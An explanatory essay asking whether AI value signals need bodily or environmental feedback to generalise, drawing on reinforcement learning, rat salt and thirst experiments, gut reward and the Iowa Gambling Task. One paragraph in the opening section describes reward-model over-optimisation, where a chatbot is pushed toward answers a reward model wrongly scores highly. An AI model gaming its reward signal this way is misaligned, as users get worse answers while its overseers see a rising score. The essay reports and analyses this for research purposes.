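# Do learned value signals in AI agents need feedback from a body or an environment to generalise?

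## Value signals, kinds of feedback, and what is being claimed

Animals learn what is good and bad for them partly from their own bodies. Food ends hunger, a burn hurts, a spoiled meal makes them sick, and these events change what they seek and avoid. Engineers train many artificial agents differently. A chatbot writes an answer, a second network scores it, and training adjusts the chatbot so that its later answers score higher. The second network learned to score from people's opinions of answers, usually without data on what happened to anyone who followed an answer. Neuroscientists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, and in particular about whether a learned sense of what is worth doing can stay reliable in unfamiliar circumstances without feedback from a body or measured results.

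Part of the disagreement arises because "reward", "feedback", "need" and "generalise" each have several meanings. Two people can accept the same experiment and draw opposite conclusions because they use one of these words differently.

### Reward, value function, reward model

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a number measuring how well it is doing. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call that number the reward and compare it to pleasure and pain. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action over the long run. A situation that brings no reward itself can still have a high value if rewards regularly follow it.

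Suppose a mouse hears a tone and then gets a piece of cheese. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, uses this case to explain temporal-difference learning, a standard rule for updating values. Write s for the tone, s′ for the moment when the cheese arrives, V for the mouse's value estimates and r for the reward. The rule is:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + δ

The quantity δ is the prediction error, the gap between what the mouse expected and what it found. At first the tone means nothing to the mouse, so V(s) = 0. Nothing follows the cheese, so V(s′) = 0 too. If the cheese is worth r = 1, then δ = [1 + 0] − 0 = 1, and the value of the tone rises from 0 to 1. Next time, the same tone and cheese give δ = [1 + 0] − 1 = 0, and the mouse learns nothing new because the cheese was as good as expected. If one day no cheese comes, r = 0 and δ = −1, so the tone's value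 falls back to 0. Practical versions of the rule change the value by only a fraction of δ at each step and usually give later rewards less weight. The rule has some biological support. De Font-Reaulx cites the 1997 work of Schultz, Dayan and Montague, who found that the activity of dopamine neurons tracks this error.

The tone got its value from the cheese, and the 1 assigned to the cheese is a stipulation. For a real mouse, the value of cheese depends on how recently the mouse has eaten, which the two lines above don't represent. The mouse's body can affect the learned value only through r or through what counts as the situation s.

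In chess, the rules set the reward, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. No such rule exists for a chatbot's reply to someone panicking about a presentation, so engineers train a network, called a reward model, to supply the number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt and the network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. That score then replaces the reward that an environment would otherwise provide.

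Reward models and value functions are both trained networks that score how good something is, but Lambert separates them by what they predict and where their training targets come from. A value function predicts the reward still to come if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. Its targets come from the agent's own recent attempts, so they change as the behaviour changes. A reward model scores a finished answer, and its targets are judgements that people made beforehand. If a value function is wrong, the rewards that actually arrive will correct it, as the missing cheese did with the tone. Inside the training loop, a reward model's score is the reward, so someone outside the loop has to correct its errors with fresh judgements or some other check.

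### Where a reward can come from

A reward can have any of four sources.

1. The state of the agent's body. Cheese restores the mouse's energy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, has a mechanical counterpart: a robot that collects empty drink cans and loses 3 points whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.
2. A measured result in the environment. The same robot gains a point for each can it collects.
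3. A human's judgement. An expert reads a health assistant's advice and decides whether it is good advice, before anyone has followed it.
4. A model trained on such judgements. A reward model reads the advice and puts out roughly the score that the expert would have given.

People can supply measured results as well as judgements. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use the example of a cake. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is telling the agent about a consequence of its recipe, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is prejudging. The same person could give both verdicts, which differ in whether the result came first and shaped the verdict. Some cases are hard to classify. A rater who laughs at a chatbot's joke and then gives it full marks is reporting a consequence, even though the form looks just like the one for rating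 untried medical advice.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning does not distinguish the body from the environment. Sutton and Barto count as environment everything that the agent cannot change at will, including an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They also include its rewards, even though these are presumably computed inside its body. By that definition, hunger and a reward model are both part of the environment. The convention suits their purposes but removes the distinction between bodily and environmental feedback. It is better to use "bodily feedback" only for signals about the agent's own condition, such as hunger, damage or battery charge, and "environmental feedback" only for measured results of the agent's actions on the world, a simulator or a program.

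Feedback from a body or an environment need not be physical. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes a simulated agent that explores a grid of fruit trees and batteries and receives reward based on its own energy. This is bodily feedback, although the body is a number in a computer. Likewise, an agent that writes a program and runs it gets feedback from its environment about whether the program works, without changing anything outside the computer.

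| Feedback | Kind | Physical, beyond the computer? |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse's energy after eating | bodily | yes |
| A grid-world agent's energy level | bodily | no |
| A can in the robot's bin | environmental | yes |
| A program that passes its tests | environmental | no |
| An expert's approval of an untried recipe | neither; a judgement | no |

It is easy to mistake evidence for the claim in one row for evidence for another. If agents trained on test runs become excellent programmers, that supports the claim about measured results but is little evidence about bodies. Similarly, we can't conclude anything about biological bodies if a simulated energy level improves an agent's choices.

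Bodily feedback can also mislead. De Font-Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about what is good for an agent, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Under the right conditions, the temporal-difference rule still learns the correct values from a noisy signal, but not from one that is systematically wrong, as when an agent for which healthy eating is what matters is rewarded for sugar. A bodily reward can therefore be as much a proxy as a reward model's score. The two may still differ in how often they are wrong and in what happens when they are.

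### What "needs feedback" can mean

The can-collecting robot has two charge levels, high and low. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average, for a reward of 2, but a search on low charge flattens the battery half the time, for a reward of −3 instead. Counting only the immediate reward, a search is worth 2 on high charge and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5 on low charge, so the robot does better to recharge when its charge is low.

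A robot learning this by trial and error has to run flat a few times, so it needs feedback while learning. Afterwards it can choose well without any more rescues, but it still needs feedback from its battery gauge as an input to each choice, because without a reading it cannot tell whether the next search is worth 2 or −0.5. These two needs are separate. A new robot given the learned values and a working gauge will choose as well as the old one without ever having run flat, whereas the old robot will not know when to recharge if its gauge breaks, despite its experience.

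The factory-fresh robot was never rescued, but it inherits the benefit of feedback because its values come from another robot's rescues. Animals inherit a good deal in this way too. Sutton and Barto mention the gazelle calf, which struggles to its feet minutes after birth and is running half an hour later. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) traces the reward functions of adults to reward circuits that are set up by the genome and then refined by contact with the environment. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, discuss theories that derive reward from homeostasis, the process that keeps variables such as temperature and energy near their set points. These theories explain why food is rewarding to a hungry animal, but they don't explain the set points themselves, which come from evolution. In an interview with Patel, *We're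 moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever suggests something similar about the part that emotions play in human judgement.

People also learn from each other's records. A child who hears that a certain mushroom is poisonous doesn't need to eat it to find out, and a language model can learn the same fact from text.

This inherited kind of need settles very little because it is so easy to satisfy. Almost any evaluation can be traced back to a person or ancestor who experienced the consequences, for example by eating a mushroom. Someone who thinks that text is enough for an artificial agent can accept this and add that text records those consequences. The two sides can still disagree about how much information is preserved in copying, and whether a record of past consequences is a good enough guide to cases it does not contain.

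### What "generalise" can mean

To generalise is to give the right evaluation in cases unlike those learned from, and cases can be unlike in several ways.

The agent's internal state may be new. The mouse learned about the tone while hungry and is now full. Nothing outside the mouse has changed, but the tone should be worth less to it.

A learned value signal may have to generalise to a new kind of situation. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) selected examples of good conduct for cases in which an AI acts by itself and could take an unethical shortcut. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that selecting examples by the scores of a preference model, which is a reward model trained on people's choices, worked worse than asking an ordinary language model to screen them. The researchers attributed this to the preference model being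 poorly calibrated about good conduct in that setting.

The body may be new, as when a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to use a reward learned from videos of human hands.

Finally, training on the signal may change the behaviour that the signal has to evaluate. A reward model learns from the kind of answers a chatbot gives at the start. Training then pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, eventually including answers unlike any the raters saw. The score keeps rising while the quality it stood for falls, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert argues that the score is at best a proxy for what people want. A common remedy is to penalise the chatbot according to how far it drifts from its starting point. This problem is worse than a change of environment, because training steers the chatbot towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

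Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. A battery gauge helps the robot when its charge changes, but not when its arm is replaced with a different one. Any test also needs an independent standard for the right evaluation. For a robot, that can be a ground-truth reward computed from whether it did the task. For advice about a career or a marriage, it is much harder to say what the standard would be.

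### Three positions

The strong claim is that an agent's values stay brittle unless it has a vulnerable body. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) come closest to it in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, where they argue that generalisation and care for others both arise from having a body that can suffer damage and die. Their wording is often more guarded (robust alignment "might only emerge" from such an agent), and they allow that a simulation can supply some of the relevant vulnerability. Their claim therefore concerns what an agent stands to lose, and does not require a biological body.

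This claim is about what is necessary, so a vulnerable agent cannot prove it by doing well or refute it by doing badly. An agent with nothing real or simulated to lose would count against the claim if its evaluations held up in new situations and under heavy training about as well as an animal's do. Another test would compare two agents that differ only in whether they can suffer lasting damage. If the vulnerable agent repeatedly coped no better with change, that would weaken the claim.

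The moderate claim is that measured consequences are enough, and the agent does not need a body of its own. Silver and Sutton hold a version of this. They want rewards to be based on what happens in the environment, and they think that relying on human prejudgement limits an agent, because it cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They are mainly interested in how capable such agents could become, which is a separate question from whether the agents would value the right things. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their essay, strongly denies that Silver and Sutton know how to make such agents care about human welfare.

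Evidence against the moderate claim could come from a language tutor that is rewarded for its pupils' exam results, if those results rose year after year while the pupils' Spanish got no better. One such case might only mean that the exam was badly chosen, but the same pattern across many carefully chosen measures would suggest that measured consequences are not enough by themselves. Their point about the ceiling would be weakened if an agent trained only on judgements found strategies that its judges could not have recognised as good.

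The opposing view is that text and human judgement are enough for learned value signals to generalise. Few people argue for it explicitly; more often it is a working assumption. Kutasov and colleagues come closest to holding it openly. They report that training on written advice, documents about a model's intended values, and stories improved Claude's behaviour in tests very different from the training material, though their full method also includes reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical later training can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

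Strong evidence against the view that learned value signals can generalise without feedback from a body or an environment would be a failure in an unfamiliar setting that better text and better judges did not fix, but a similar amount of training on measured results did. A single failure without these comparisons would not refute the view, because its defenders could fairly blame the quality of the text or the judges.

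## Rats, salt and sugar: when value follows a change in the body

A change in an animal's own state is the easiest kind of new case to test, because an experimenter can make a rat hungry, thirsty or short of salt overnight and leave everything else in its cage the same. Psychologists have run such tests for decades, and two of their results seem to conflict. In one, rats correctly valued something in a bodily state they had never been in. In the other, rats in a new state behaved as if nothing had changed, unless they had already tasted the reward in that state.

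### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve female rats to associate levers with tastes. Each time one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a squirt of salt solution through a tube implanted in its mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. Pressing the lever had no effect. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes flattening themselves against the far wall.

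Then one night the experimenters injected two drugs that reproduce the hormonal signals of a severe sodium shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their feed, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers came out without any squirts, so the rats could not find out how salt now tasted. When the salt lever first appeared, they approached, sniffed, gripped and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever came out. Robinson and Berridge also scored the rats' faces from slow-motion video, and more than 80% of the rats responded to the salt lever with the tongue and paw licking that rats normally show to a pleasant taste.

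The other two levers served as controls. The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not change and they kept ignoring the blank one, so the drugs had not simply made them excitable or drawn to levers in general. Later that day, the rats received the salt squirts again and now mostly liked them, but the salt lever became no more attractive, which is hard to explain if its appeal came from relearning. After the rats had several days to restore their sodium, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

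Twelve rats is a small sample, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the animals to treat another lever as attractive. That could have helped, but it does not explain why the blank lever did not become more attractive. It is harder to rule out that the rats had been slightly short of salt at some point, had eaten faintly salty feed, and had learned from it. They would then have had to generalise from a trace of salt to a concentration that had always disgusted them.

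The temporal-difference rule cannot produce this behaviour. If each salty squirt counts as r = −1, the lever's value V falls to −1 during training. V is still −1 when the test begins, because the rule changes a value only after an outcome. The test delivers no squirt, so r = 0, δ = 0 − (−1) = +1, and V rises towards 0. A rat following this rule would avoid the lever at first and gradually become indifferent to it. Adding the rat's sodium level to the situation s doesn't help by itself, because the rat has no outcomes at the new level to learn from.

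Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from earlier work by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues. Leaving out later rewards, it is:

value now = r + log κ

Here r is the value learned in training and κ (kappa) is a number representing the current state of the brain and body. In the training state κ = 1, so log κ = 0 and the salt lever is worth −1. If the sodium shortage raises κ to about 7.4, then log κ = 2 and the salt lever is worth −1 + 2 = +1. Applying the same κ to the sugar lever would raise its value from +1 to +3, but the rats showed no extra interest in that lever, so κ has to act on salt alone. This requires the rat to remember which lever comes before salt, not just which lever is bad.

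Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, base their explanation on the difference between two kinds of learning. A model-free system stores only how good or bad things turned out, while a model-based one stores what happens next and works out the value when needed. They argue that the salt lever calls up the identity of the coming taste, and that the rat's present state then determines what this taste is worth. In the simplest version, which goes back to Pavlov, the lever partly reactivates the brain's response to the taste. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that the κ formula describes the result without explaining how a brain produces it, and that nobody had yet written down a full algorithm. A later computational model, *Reward Bases*, reproduces the rats' behaviour by keeping a separate value estimate for each type of reward and weighting the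 estimates by current need. The model still needs some source for the right salt weight in a state that the animal has never experienced.

Measurements from the brain suggest that the body's state acts on r itself. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The salt lever and the sodium shortage together raised Fos sharply in several reward-related regions, while the shortage alone raised it less and in fewer places. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt itself pushed the activity of dopamine neurons below baseline in rats with normal sodium levels. After sodium depletion, the same neurons responded to salt even more strongly than they had to sugar.

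### The sugar-water lever

In the late 1980s Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned sugar water and the other earned dry food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them press and pull without delivering either reward. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets don't, so thirsty rats would be expected to favour the action that had earned sugar water. They did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Otherwise it made no difference which reward an action had earned. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) summarises these experiments and uses the term "incentive learning" for finding out what a reward is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state.

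Their own experiment changed only the degree of thirst. Over six days, 32 rats alternated between being thirsty and having free access to water. Half tasted a flavoured, sweet or starchy drink on their thirsty days, and half tasted it on the days with free water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Finally, half of each group drank as much water as they liked before the experimenters counted every rat's lever presses in a half-hour test without rewards.

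| State when first tasting the drink | State at the test | Presses, as % of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| not thirsty | not thirsty | 40 |
| thirsty | not thirsty | 107 |
| not thirsty | thirsty | 66 |
| thirsty | thirsty | 53 |

Only the 40% group differed reliably from the others. The rats in the second row had only had the drink when thirsty, and they went on treating it as valuable. They worked as hard for it when they were not thirsty as when they were. The groups were small (eight rats each) and varied a good deal, so the apparent gap between 107% and the two lower figures may be due to chance.

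In a follow-up by Lopez and colleagues, each of 24 rats could earn one drink with one action and a second drink with another. Each rat had tasted only one of the two drinks while not thirsty. When tested with their thirst quenched, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that drink. The early tasting had therefore taught them about that particular drink, and they combined this with separate knowledge of which action produced it.

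The pattern holds for other needs. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making rats less hungry did not reduce their lever pressing for food pellets unless they had already eaten the pellets when not hungry. In a particularly clear case from 1979, Hendersen and Graham taught rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp, then tested them in a cold room, where the heat should have been welcome. The rats kept avoiding the lamp until they had felt its heat in the cold.

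Shipley and Colwill found an exception when they used weaker sugar water, which thirsty rats valued properly without any special experience. This is probably because weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had been drinking when thirsty all their lives. Whether a rat has relevant experience depends on what it treats as similar, as well as on what the experimenter has given it.

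### Why one lever and not the other

Salt may be special, but that alone does not explain these results. A sodium shortage can kill, so evolution may have built in a rule that salt is good when sodium is low. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* even suggests that salt is the only food known to switch between punishing and rewarding with the state of the body. But lack of water kills faster, and a rat presumably has built-in machinery for thirst too. Results also differ among studies that used salt. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats failed to pursue actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it while short of sodium. In other studies, deprived rats did press more on a lever closely paired with salt.

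Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, propose two processes. In the first, the pull of a cue that predicts a reward changes directly with the animal's needs, even if the animal has never experienced the reward in that state. In the second, deliberate actions depend on the value the animal has assigned to their outcome, which changes only if the animal experiences that outcome in the relevant state. This account fits both main results, because the salt lever was a cue that achieved nothing when touched, while rats pressed the sugar-water lever to get the sugar water.

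In many of these experiments, the rat performs two actions to reach the food: it presses a lever, then pushes open a flap. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier findings that changes in hunger altered flap-pushing at once, without the rat tasting the food again, but did not alter lever pressing. When the experimenters removed the flap, so that the rat could eat straight after pressing the lever, lever pressing also became directly sensitive to hunger. The difference therefore seems to depend less on the kind of response than on how close it is to the food.

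Balleine and colleagues tested this with a two-step task. Sixteen thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, which earned them sugar solution in one session. Straight after that session, half of the rats received an injection that causes illness. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In the next day's unrewarded test, the rats injected straight away performed the final step less often than the others, but the opening step just as often. In a second experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again after the illness made them perform the opening step less often, but made no further difference to the final step. Rats were most likely to perform the final step within two seconds of the opening one.

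Dickinson tells a similar story about himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that would make closeness matter. It is a hypothesis fitted to results like these. On this account the brain makes two sorts of learned prediction. One is a general estimate of how well things are going to go, much like a value function. The others are narrow predictions about the body, for example that a salty taste is about to arrive. Both kinds reach circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that the genome lays down, and these circuits also receive signals about what the body needs. A change in the body can then change behaviour by two pathways:

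1. The general estimate changes, because the animal has learned from experience that this outcome is good in this state.
2. The narrow prediction stays as it was, and the innate circuits respond to it differently. A prediction of salt gets a negative response when sodium is plentiful and a positive one when it is short.

The rats at the salt lever had no relevant experience for the first pathway to use, but the second could work because the squirt followed the lever so closely that the prediction of salt was strong. Both pathways failed with the sugar-water lever. The rats had not learned that sugar water is good for thirst, and Byrnes suggests that narrow bodily predictions fade quickly with delay, distraction and intervening steps. If so, the prospect of pressing a lever, walking to the drink and swallowing it would give the innate circuits little to respond to. The rat's brain contained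 all the information needed for the right choice, but the parts that held it did not share it with each other.

Dayan and Berridge discuss an alternative suggested by Daw, Niv and Dayan. The rat may be able to work out the new value of sugar water, but with low confidence because the state is unfamiliar, so it follows an established habit until tasting the sugar water resolves the uncertainty. Predictions from cues might be less uncertain because they don't require estimating whether an action will work. Drugs that block dopamine weaken the pull of reward cues but leave incentive learning intact, which counts against a single shared system. Dayan and Berridge nevertheless regard the question as open.

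An experiment could distinguish these accounts by putting a gap of, say, thirty seconds between the salt lever and the squirt. If Byrnes is right, the instant change should shrink as the gap grows, even in rats that have clearly learned what the lever predicts. If cues respond directly to need, most of the change should remain when the cue is well learned. The two-step experiments cannot distinguish the accounts because their first step was both earlier and one action further from the food.

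### Taste now, digestion later

The tongue and nose respond to food at once, but signals about whether it was nourishing arrive much later. Taste is therefore a proxy for nourishment, and it can be wrong. A calorie-free sweetener tastes sweet but provides no energy, much as over-optimisation can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Unlike an unchecked score, however, the value an animal places on a flavour can be corrected by signals from the gut.

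In *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) measured this correction in people. They needed to add calories that nobody could taste, so they mixed maltodextrin, a bland carbohydrate, into low-fat yogurt. People easily detected it, apparently by its texture, so the researchers added a nearly calorie-free thickener to the comparison yogurt. When 33 volunteers tried to pick the odd one out of three flavoured samples, 36% succeeded, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

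In the main experiment, 52 healthy volunteers ate two flavours of yogurt at home, each on two days. One flavour had 102 extra kilocalories per portion and the other had 1.8, a difference the volunteers could not taste. The extra calories shifted their preference, measured by how much they ate, towards the high-calorie flavour, but did not change their ratings of how pleasant it was.

Ribeiro and colleagues found the increase only in the 28 people who had initially eaten less of that flavour or equal amounts of both, and concluded that conditioning had worked only for them. That conclusion is less certain than the overall result, because people who score low on a first measurement tend to score higher on the next by chance alone, and high scorers tend to score lower. A small real increase in everybody, combined with this effect, would also produce a rise in the low group and no change in the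 high group. The average shift across all 52 people doesn't depend on how they are divided.

In *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue that the primary reward from food is a signal that arises in the gut during digestion. This signal keeps food rewarding, operates below awareness, and depends on the body's current state. They treat flavour and other earlier signals as secondary or proxy rewards, which help an animal to learn and plan but do not sustain its interest by themselves. Dana Small, a co-author, goes further in *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025). She and Sung argue that signals from beyond the mouth are both necessary and sufficient to sustain food reward, and that a delicious flavour is neither necessary nor sufficient.

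Rolls (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, argues that flavour is the main reward in food, and that signals from the gut adjust and train the value of flavours. In monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, respond to the taste, smell and texture of food. As a monkey drinks its fill of glucose solution, one of these neurons can stop responding to glucose while still responding to blackcurrant juice. Neurons in the primary taste cortex, one stage earlier, keep responding to the taste whether or not the monkey wants it. Rolls concludes that the primate brain represents what a food is before it represents the food's value. Rolls also warns that rodent brains are organised differently, and much of the evidence for the view that gut signals are the main reward comes from rodents.

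Part of the dispute is about what "primary" means. Weber and colleagues ask what keeps a flavour rewarding over many meals, while the recordings Rolls describes concern what the animal values during a single meal, so they could both be right. The yogurt experiment supports Weber and colleagues in one respect, since calories changed how much people ate without making the flavour seem nicer. But the volunteers also came to eat more of the flavour that had brought almost no calories, and four days is too short to show whether that flavour's appeal would have faded.

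The salt experiment is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the digestive view. When the sodium-depleted rats received the salty squirts again, they licked and swallowed with apparent pleasure, although the taste had always disgusted them before. They had never learned from eating that strong salt relieves a sodium shortage. At least for sodium, then, need alone can make a taste rewarding before the gut can confirm that it helps. Weber and colleagues might count the salty taste as a proxy reward that evolution supplied, but it fits less easily with Sung and Small's description of flavours as secondary rewards whose value comes from conditioning.

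The gut's signals can also be wrong. Sung and Small cite a trial in which people ate a daily snack for eight weeks, either a fatty, sugary one or a leaner one with the same calories. Those who ate the fatty snack came to like a low-fat test food less, although the groups did not differ in weight gain. Sung and Small suspect that such diets dull the body's response to nutrients. If so, a diet can gradually distort the signal that should correct how much a person likes its flavours.

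### What the rats did not have to learn

The salt-deprived rats had learned from experience that a particular lever comes before a salty taste, and this knowledge carried over unchanged to their new state. They had not learned that salt is good for an animal short of sodium, and they didn't need to, because that rule seems to be inherited. Hormonal signals of the shortage supplied the remaining input when the rats chose, and the lever lost most of its appeal once the shortage ended. The rats therefore needed feedback from the body during the test, even though they had never felt any benefit from salt.

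This works only if the animal remembers what the outcome was. If the rats had remembered only a score of −1 for the lever, a signal from the body could not have shown whether to reverse that score or the score of a lever that came before an electric shock. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may make such memories less specific, so that an animal remembers a particular flavour only as something like "tasty food". That memory can still make the animal seek food, but a change that affects only one flavour no longer alters this behaviour.

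Rats seem to need little reasoning to revalue salt. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with flexible thought, still revalued what they had learned when they became short of sodium. Such an inherited rule works quickly and without practice, but it covers only the needs that evolution has provided for, and it may apply only to events a step or two before eating or drinking. When sugar water came at the end of a longer sequence of actions, rats had to drink some while thirsty before its value to them changed.

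## People who lack bodily feedback, and goals with no bodily payoff

Rats have always needed salt, so they had plenty of time to evolve a rule for it. People have no evolved rule for choosing socks, investments or business partners, yet most of them handle these choices. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, suspects that emotions make this possible. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man still spoke well, solved small puzzles and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever infers that emotions may adjust the human value function in some important way that evolution hardcoded, and that people may need this to be effective in the world.

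Sutskever also argues that emotions could help with modern decisions because they are simple. Complex mechanisms can be very useful, but simple ones are useful in a wider range of situations. Most human emotions come from earlier mammals, and they still serve people well in a world very different from the one they evolved in. A teenager learning to drive can immediately tell how badly it is going without being given a score, and can drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever allows for exceptions, such as addiction, and hunger in people surrounded by food.

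The argument is tentative. Patel asked whether a language model might pick up the same thing from pre-training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Sutskever replied that it could, and that he was only saying this was not certain. He also pointed out that people learn mathematics and programming reliably, although their distant ancestors did neither, and took this as a sign that people may have a better way of learning. If so, that might also explain their sound judgement about money, leaving less for emotions to explain.

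### From a damaged brain to the body

The man with the socks was probably a patient known as Elliot (or EVR), or someone very like him. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) recount in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that Elliot lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, on both sides of his brain because of a tumour. Afterwards he scored normally or better on tests of memory, attention, estimation and even social knowledge, but in his own life he could not plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. Later tests found that he and other patients with similar damage had trouble expressing emotion and experiencing feelings.

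Elliot's injury was to his brain, and his body was as capable of hunger and pain as before, so his case alone can't show that good judgement depends on signals from the body. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed a link between the two in his somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). On this account, when a person considers an option, the brain calls up a bodily reaction, perhaps a tightening gut or a faster pulse, based on how such options have turned out before. Brain regions that monitor the body register the reaction, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects it with the option. The reaction marks the option as promising or unpromising, and the person thinks carefully only about the promising ones. Someone without these markers has to reason through every option, and will either take hours to decide or choose something that anyone else would have dismissed immediately.

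Damasio also allows for a shortcut, which he calls the "as-if" loop. Once the brain has learned what reaction to expect, it can simulate the reaction without waiting for the body to produce it. The body loop, in contrast, runs through the gut, heart and muscles. The shortcut makes the hypothesis more plausible, since the body reacts slowly, but also much harder to test.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) objects to the order of events in Damasio's account. Damasio had written of a squirrel that saw a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran". The squirrel's body would not have jolted unless its brain had already recognised the cat as dangerous, so the bodily reaction seems to add nothing to the evaluation. Damasio can answer that the jolt helps to turn an evaluation into a decision. But somatic markers still differ from the signals from digestion.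 When the gut detects calories in a yogurt, the brain gets new information about the yogurt, whereas a sweaty palm over a risky bet adds no information about the bet, because it depends on what the brain has already learned. Even if Damasio is right, then, somatic markers help to produce choices but do not provide independent evidence about their consequences.

### Four decks of cards

Most of the evidence for somatic markers comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. The player starts with a loan of $2,000, usually in toy money, and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some cards also carry a loss. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ, except that some are worse than others. Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, reprint the original payoffs, which for the first ten cards of each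 deck are:

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, and one who took them all from C and D would gain $2,500. But A and B look better at first. A player drawing from deck B wins $800 over the first eight cards, then loses $1,250 on the ninth.

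Damasio's group in Iowa published the first results in 1994. Their 44 healthy volunteers gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex went on preferring the bad ones. Two years later the group measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, in seven such patients and 12 healthy people. Everyone reacted after winning or losing, but only the healthy players began to react before choosing a card as well, and they reacted more strongly before a risky one.

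In 1997 the group stopped ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. About 30% of the healthy players never worked out how the decks differed but still played normally, while half of the patients worked it out but still played badly. These patients seem to have had the right information but been unable to act on it, much as Elliot did well on tests but badly in life.

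Dunn and colleagues reviewed the research that followed and concluded that the game no longer gave the hypothesis strong support. One problem is that players seem to understand the game earlier than Damasio's group thought. When Maia and McClelland asked 20 healthy players more specific questions in 2004, those who were choosing well could nearly always say enough about the decks to explain their choices. Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so the players' bodies could still have reacted even earlier. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, checked this with 32 people playing for real money. Most of them knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Until then, their skin responses ahead of a choice did not differ between good and bad decks.

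Their responses after a loss did differ between the decks during those early rounds, but only in the players who showed that they understood the game. This is a much weaker result than Damasio needs. The bad decks carry bigger losses, so we would expect a bigger response after a loss, and players who pay attention to the losses might well both sweat more and learn more.

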